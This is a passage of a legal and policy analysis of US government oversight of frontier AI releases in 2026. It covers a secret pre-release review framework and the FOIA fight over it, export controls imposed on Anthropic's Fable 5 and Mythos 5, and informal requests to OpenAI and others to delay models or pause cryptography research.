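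The second reason, that the document is changing, explains a short delay better than a permanent refusal. Agencies often publish guidance and revise it later. If the framework was finished enough to apply to companies in August, the government could have published it with a version number.

### What secrecy does to accountability

The most obvious harm is to companies outside the process. People in the industry told Semafor that some firms that were not briefed may not join the review because they know too little about it. That would defeat the purpose of the order, since a newcomer's model can be just as dangerous as OpenAI's. Smaller companies also cannot plan releases around a deadline they have not seen.

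Large developers know more about the framework, but they are also in a weak position. If an official asks for two extra weeks, a company working from memory cannot easily show that the framework allows no extension. An organisation that fails to get early access cannot tell whether it failed a security check, applied to the wrong office or lacked White House connections.

The same lack of information makes it hard to challenge a decision in court. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit group filed in a lawsuit over the framework, states that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." To decide whether an agency's decision is final, a judge needs to know who made it and what its consequences are. Because several officials share the review and the framework is unpublished, a developer might have to sue just to learn whether there was a decision.

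Congress and voters cannot check for favouritism either. The Center for American Progress imagines an election year in which the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model and refuses the Democrats. There is no sign that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have no list of partners or published criteria to help them detect it.

### The freedom-of-information lawsuit

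Under the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies must release records to anyone who requests them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Protect Democracy requested the framework, its legal basis and the names of its participants on 7 August 2026. After receiving no documents, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau on 1 September. Only the cyber office had replied on the substance, saying it needed more than the usual 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

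The lawsuit brought faster answers, but not useful ones. In mid-September the government produced 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that he learned little from them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the cyber office answered for all four defendants that it would release nothing, and it sent an index that describes the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

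| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying approved trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index is more informative than the 132 pages. The messages show that officials were clearing partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before the limited launch of GPT-5.6. They drew the partners from confidential customer lists sent to the cyber office, so it seems that developers propose names and the government approves them. The only record the government offered on the framework's legal authority is a draft of an order that Trump had not yet signed. The government may have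 other legal advice that the search did not find, but a separate statute would have been the obvious thing to cite.

In early November the administration was still refusing to release the documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

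Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. It is probably the government's strongest ground, because judges usually defer to the government on what would harm national security. But in August a White House official defended the secrecy by saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order provides for a classified benchmark and does not mention classifying the framework. Officials may have classified the text later. President Obama's 2009 order on classification permitted this even after a request for the document, if a senior official was involved. Alternatively, the seven pages may mix classified thresholds with ordinary procedure, in which case the agency should normally release the ordinary parts. The government maintains that it cannot separate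 them.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute forbids disclosure. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Some messages about partners might contain such information. A description of the government's own review procedure seems less likely to qualify.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the President. It fits the draft order well but a finished framework less well, because the deliberative privilege covers the debate before a decision, not the decision itself. The exemption is also limited to documents within or between agencies, and officials had already shown the framework to companies with their own interests at stake. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents.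 But in *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013) a federal judge refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive that had circulated widely in the government.

### Business secrets, volunteered and compelled

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from someone else. Courts long gave more protection to information a company volunteered than to information it was legally required to provide.

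The leading case was *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up an institute that wrote safety reports on plants and voluntarily gave them to the Commission on condition that the Commission keep them private. A public-interest group requested the reports. The appeals court in Washington kept an older test for compelled information, which the government could withhold only if it showed that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get in future. But the court allowed the government to withhold volunteered information if the company would not customarily release it to the public.

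The court reasoned that a company required to report will keep doing so, but one that reports voluntarily may stop if its confidential information is made public. The majority treated the nuclear industry's reports as voluntary because the Commission had not used its power to compel them. This rule might have made a developer's test results easier for the public to get under a mandatory reporting law than under a voluntary agreement.

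The Supreme Court largely removed the difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each shop received from the federal food-stamp programme. The lower courts ordered disclosure because the shops had not shown that it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court reversed, 6–3, finding no such requirement in the statute. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

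*Argus Leader* makes it easier for the government to withhold the developers' customer lists, whether or not the framework is truly voluntary. Companies usually keep such lists private, and the order's confidentiality language would help show that the government assured developers it would do the same. Since a 2016 reform, the agency must normally also foresee actual harm from disclosure, but the government could cite the risk that hackers would target the customers.

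The names of the approved partners are a harder case. Some partners may have announced their early access, so their names would no longer be private. More importantly, Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from outside the government. When Bloomberg sought the names of banks that had borrowed from the Federal Reserve, an appeals court in New York ruled in 2010 that the exemption did not apply because the loans were the Federal Reserve's own decisions. Protect Democracy could argue that approving a trusted partner is also a government decision, even if the name first appeared on a customer list. The court in Washington would not have to follow that ruling, and the government might still be able to withhold the names under Exemption 1.

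A victory could also come too late to be useful. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of information requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests. Protect Democracy got its refusal sooner, in 12 weeks. But developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and officials may have revised the framework several times before a judge reads the 31 July version.

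## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, through a private letter to the company. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the licence requirement was the first known American use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national-security grounds.

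Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic built Fable for the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations.

### Nineteen days

The main events took place within about three weeks:

- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public.
- 12 June: At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Within hours it shuts off both models for every customer in the world.
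- 26 June: Lutnick lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list has more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- 30 June: Commerce lifts the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 remains limited to approved American organisations.

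The letter restricted access only for foreigners, but Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American businesses with entirely American staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it did this "to ensure compliance". An Atlantic Council analysis mentions reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

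Five members of the US Senate (2026) wrote to the administration on 3 August that customers and allies would plan around this kind of uncertainty, perhaps by switching to Chinese models. They noted that shares in one Chinese AI lab had roughly doubled after the suspension.

### Two accounts of 12 June

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported that they had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to the administration.

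The two sides disagree about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

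Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to settle the question. Anthropic's account is more detailed, and independent experts found it credible. But even if a demonstration reveals only minor flaws, a skilled attacker might find worse ones with the same method. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have similar narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. That argument is hard to answer without a published threshold for how serious a weakness must be to block a release.

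Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic cooperated. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that the administration had asked the company to pause the models, without success. Another told FOX Business that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It seems likely, then, that officials made a request and Anthropic declined it.

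Anthropic had reason to think the launch was acceptable to the government. It had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with American officials and the British AISI, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Since no law required approval, the approval may only have meant that the testers raised no objection. An official told FOX Business that Anthropic had not met expectations set before the launch, which could also be true.

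The government's reasons varied too. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. If the order was a response to the weakness in Fable, Anthropic could fix that, but it could do little to speed up the government's security work. Lutnick gave the duration of the restrictions only as "until further notice".

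### A licence requirement by letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, known as "dual-use" items. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this through published regulations. A company looks up its product and the destination, and applies for a licence if the rules require one.

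An is-informed letter is much quicker. The bureau privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence, and the requirement applies at once, without public comment. The bureau had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The June letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The term broadly covers companies incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

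The deemed-export rule allowed the letter to cover people inside the United States. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the safeguards.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence use by people from particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter did not identify the military-intelligence use the models would serve, and it covered all foreigners, not only those from the countries in the regulation. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had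 never used that power before.

The 2018 Act also sets out a process for identifying emerging technologies that includes consultation between agencies and public notice. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. Their letter, the US House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models.

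### Is using a model an export?

Fable users send prompts to a remote computer and receive answers, but never a copy of the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written three days after the order, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's legal theory plausible on its face. But he argues that the theory's strength depends on whether Commerce was controlling the model's weights, its answers or any use of it.

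The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Sending them abroad would be an export, and giving a foreign engineer in California access to them would probably be a deemed export. But the weights of a model like Fable stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect some of Anthropic's employees but not its ordinary users.

A control on answers would go further. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. However, the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models without mentioning particular answers or identifying the controlled items they might help produce. A ban that also covers harmless requests, such as asking Fable for a recipe, is much broader than a control on a few dangerous answers.

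The deemed-export rule covers use of the model itself only if that use involves a "release" of technology. The bureau said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, nor is merely having potential access to it. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that calling an exchange with Fable a release is "a considerable stretch".

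The government's best reply is that distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without anyone copying its weights. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct part of the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing software a deemed export, it is unclear why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

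One more precedent helps the government. In 2025 the bureau warned that giving remote access to advanced chips for AI training could require a licence if it might support military intelligence in countries such as China. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes this guidance but says the bureau has not historically regulated remote access in general. The guidance would support a narrower order against suspicious users in particular countries better than it supports a worldwide ban.

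Congress had been working on this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let Commerce control "remote access", which the US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is located. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and the department would have to keep congressional committees informed of regulations it planned under the new power. Supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting American AI chips through the cloud, but the wording would cover a model too. The Senate had not passed the bill when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

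The January vote shows that the House thought the law on remote access needed attention, but it would not settle in court whether Commerce already had the power that the House voted to grant. A federal appeals court considered a similar question in 2022, after the Commerce Department restricted exports to a Chinese textile company that it accused of using forced labour. The company pointed to a pending bill that would have expressly added human-rights abuses to the relevant part of the 2018 Act. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, rejected the inference that Commerce therefore lacked the power, because such a bill could settle an argument about existing law.

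Together, the arguments suggest that ordinary use of a model is not an export under current rules, especially when the user and the computer are both in the United States.

### Who assessed the risk

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation on 15 July in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

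When Jayapal asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler said the job belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI. CAISI can test models but has no power to restrict them. The bureau has that power but relied on others for testing. This division of labour could work well if the testers wrote down their findings and the bureau had to act on them. But Kessler did not publish an evaluation, and Transformer had reported that CAISI's tests played little part in the decision. Kessler's and Transformer's accounts could both be true if CAISI examined the weakness and political officials then decided what to do about it.

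Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but he said an is-informed letter does not require their sign-off. The bureau can therefore create a licence requirement with less review than a single application under that requirement must receive. His answer did not resolve the House members' question about the separate process for identifying emerging technologies.

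There is a reasonable case for moving quickly if foreign spies are about to obtain a dangerous product, because waiting for four departments to agree could defeat the purpose. Governments usually make up for such haste under emergency powers by reviewing the decision soon afterwards, but Kessler described no such review for the June letter. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were increasingly making policy in private letters to single companies. Several other members wanted clear guidelines for AI, according to Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), and Kessler expected more rules on model releases. He also reminded developers that the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

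### The terms of release

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of applying for licences, although the June letter explained how to apply. Its technical staff met officials almost daily. Individual licences make sense for a factory that sells a hundred machines a year, but not for a service that Anthropic said reached hundreds of millions of people.

The first result was the letter of 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not say what the protocols were. He removed the licence requirement for the approved organisations instead of granting them licences, so the usual review by other departments apparently did not apply. He also reserved the right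 to change the list at any time.

Four days later he lifted the remaining controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others exploit them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

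Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

Most of this is sensible, and Anthropic already did some of it under its agreement with CAISI. But the government now had a way to enforce it. Under the CAISI agreement, a developer that stopped cooperating would face no automatic penalty, while Anthropic now risked losing its best products. The commitments also covered future models, not just the two in the original order. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures.

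Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because the President's order had just disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The five senators said the negotiations took place "outside of public view". Reporters saw the letters, but neither side published the full terms or explained which changes had satisfied the government. Another developer whose model had a similar weakness therefore could not tell whether to repair the model, restrict its customers or make promises about its next one. The senators asked the administration what legal authority it had to demand changes from developers under threat of export controls, and how it recorded those changes.

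### Retaliation or last resort

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months before June. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

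In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Judge Rita Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling it a threat. According to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a related case under another statute was still pending in Washington in late July.

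The ruling makes suspicion of the export order reasonable, although it did not concern that order. Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which thinks the government should be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, told MeriTalk that the decision appeared to fail the test of consistent treatment.

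There is also substantial evidence that the order was not part of a vendetta. A different department issued it, and the warning came from a company with a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks, which would be surprising if the order were part of a vendetta. Two weeks after the order, the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it agreed, whereas Anthropic had apparently refused.

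An anonymous White House official quoted in the Atlantic Council analysis called the export controls "a last resort" and said the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. This explains why the government moved from a request to an order, but it does not explain the order's scope very well. Both sides say the urgent calls and the letter came on the same day, so officials turned to their last resort quickly. They could have first tried restricting users in a few countries, or exempted Anthropic's foreign engineers from the start instead of two weeks later.

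Officials most likely had a real security concern and acted hastily against a company they already distrusted. Proving more would require the government's internal messages. Without a written account of the risk, even an honest decision would be hard to distinguish from a vindictive one.

### What a court could review

The June letter would easily have met the ordinary test for final agency action, because it took effect at once and disobeying it was a crime. Meeting it would not have helped Anthropic, because the US Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers the rules on public comment, the judicial-review provisions and section 558, which protects licence applicants and holders.

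One exception is that the department must offer a hearing before it imposes civil penalties. A company could therefore get a hearing by defying the order and waiting for the government to seek a penalty. In *Hawkes*, the Supreme Court refused to make landowners risk penalties in this way.

Courts can still conduct a limited review of export-control decisions. FedEx, the delivery company, challenged the Commerce Department's claim that the company could be liable for helping customers break export rules even if it did not know they were doing so. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Millett (2022) ruled against FedEx but held that the 2018 Act does not rule out every lawsuit. A company can still argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To win, it must show more than an ordinary mistake in reading the statute; the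 department must have "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand".

The Chinese textile company lost its case under the same standard eleven days later. Katsas relied on a clause that lets the Commerce Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act, unless some law prohibits it. He also wrote that courts owe the government extra deference on national security, and he doubted that breaking the department's own regulations could count as acting *ultra vires*. The strongest arguments that using Fable is not an export come from those regulations and the bureau's explanations of them, so a judge could agree with the arguments and still leave the Anthropic order in place.

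Constitutional claims offer a better chance. A company can argue that the government punished it for its speech, or took away something valuable without giving it notice and a chance to respond. The trial court in the FedEx case considered a due-process claim on its merits but rejected it under a lenient standard. Anthropic won on both retaliation and lack of notice in the Pentagon case. In a case about the export order, however, the government would argue that the danger was too urgent for advance notice, and the result might depend on the disputed evidence about Fable's safeguards.

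The Pentagon case also shows how much the exemption matters. Anthropic won most of its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, including one under section 558, but lost its separate *ultra vires* claim. The 2018 Act would have barred the successful statutory claims and left Anthropic with a version of the *ultra vires* claim.

Anthropic did not sue over the export order before Commerce lifted it, but one of its customers did. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the request largely moot.

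A formal approval system would have given the government more power over Fable in one respect, because Anthropic would have needed permission to release the model. But an ordinary licensing statute would have given the company criteria to meet, notice of the government's objections and a court that could review the decision. The June letter was just as binding and provided none of these. Anthropic's statement asked for a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process through which the government can block unsafe models. Until Congress creates one, a developer that receives such a letter has a strong reason to negotiate. Anthropic regained limited use of Mythos in two weeks by making promises, while its final victory over the Pentagon took six months.

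## Government requests to delay or limit a release

OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 when officials asked, though it never received a letter like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. By December, there were reports of two more requests, one about sharing models with British testers and one about research on encryption. Lawyers call this kind of pressure jawboning, meaning that an official gets a private party to act by asking or threatening, without issuing a legal order.

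### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had spent about a month showing GPT-5.6 to the government, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Altman told his staff about the request on 24 June and discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick the same day. According to The Information, he wrote in a memo on 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

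The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages but had not expected the government to approve each customer. The company told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it shared names with the government, which gave feedback.

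OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. It objected to making "this kind of government access process" the "long-term default" and said the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It agreed to the limit as a "short-term step" because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. According to the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone.

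CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", which a source had confirmed the day before. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official denied that the government had given any green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had spoken of a green light from government leaders.

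### What existed in writing

No written order to OpenAI has become public, and the White House statement implies that there was none. There was also no finished standard, because the framework under Executive Order 14409 was still five weeks from completion. OpenAI presented the preview as a stopgap until the framework was ready.

OpenAI's safety rules define a "critical" level of hacking ability, and the company said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, did not reach it. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete attack without help. The government did not say publicly what level it considered too dangerous.

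The only reported reason comes from an anonymous source, who told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards on models that powerful. The concern is plausible, but it doesn't explain why access was safe for 20 companies but not for 200, or what test result would end the preview.

The government is withholding messages about approved partners from Protect Democracy, the earliest of which dates from 25 June. That message may have concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but it could instead have concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5, for which Lutnick approved a list of organisations the next day. If it went to OpenAI, the government was approving customers in writing two weeks before it denied granting any permission. Approving a partner is different from approving a release, but the difference was small while only approved partners could use the model.

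### Later models

The messages about partners continue until 17 September, so the practice outlasted GPT-5.6. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra, its first GPT-6 model, had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This restriction was narrower than the one on GPT-5.6, because ordinary users would still get the model. OpenAI may have chosen it under its own safety rules, without any request from Washington.

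No similar request is publicly known for Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had promised in July to give the government frontier models before release, so officials probably tested Fable 5.2, but testing does not necessarily delay a release. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

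The lack of reported requests is only weak evidence that none were made. VandeHei wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (6 December 2026) that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He named no models, companies or sources, so outsiders cannot check his claims. If he is right, the White House's July statement is misleading about how releases work.

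### Sharing models with Britain

In September 2026 the US administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British AISI before release, which put American testers first. By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

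A developer that wanted to keep working with AISI had to weigh that against its relations with the US government, which could block its exports. The British government had no decision to appeal, and it could not claim that the US had breached an agreement to allow the models' export.

The reversal, like the request, was informal. Two days after the Telegraph report, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the framework's open questions. The companies may have received a clearer answer in private.

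### Research on encryption

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secret. The request concerned research inside the companies, not the release of a model. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a milder version of the request, under which only small, defined teams would continue the research in close coordination with the agency.

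VandeHei traces the matter to private conversations that began in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken commonly used encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

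In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement did not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause.

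The news agency AFP took this to mean the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). That is the natural reading, but the companies may have accepted part of the request. Limiting who sees the findings is similar to limiting who does the research, and a small team could continue the research under either limit.

The statement is some evidence that developers can refuse at least part of a request. The White House even promoted the statement on X. But OpenAI and Anthropic were acting together, and the government needed them to keep reporting what they found. A single company with a finished model and impatient customers would find it harder to refuse.

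### When a request becomes a threat

American officials may try to persuade private companies, but the First Amendment forbids them to suppress speech through coercion. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not punish anyone, but it thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and sent its lists to the police. Officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the listed books. One wholesaler stopped selling them, and four publishers sued. The Court ruled for the publishers because businesses do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

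*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, New York's head of financial services had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its breaches of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. It asked whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. Four factors help to answer this, though none is decisive:

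1. the official's choice of words and tone;
2. the official's regulatory authority over the recipient;
3. whether the recipient perceived a threat;
4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

A month later, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how hard it can be to bring such a case. Two states and five social-media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had to link a platform's decision about their own posts to pressure from a particular official and show that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had begun restricting similar posts before much of the government contact and had continued to use their own judgement.

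### The factors applied to GPT-5.6

Accounts of the wording differ. OpenAI wrote of a request, and Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But according to sources in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing the model publicly without prior approval from government agencies. In Axios's softer version, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, but he still treated approval as something OpenAI needed. A recording or note of the call would be the most important evidence in any lawsuit.

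Regulatory authority is the strongest argument that the request was coercive. The two White House offices that made it cannot penalise a developer, but Lutnick runs the Commerce Department, which had restricted Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis, describes the department's use of export controls on an AI model as novel. OpenAI might therefore have eventually defeated a similar order in court, but it would have had to take its model offline, or at least cut off foreigners' access, during the case.

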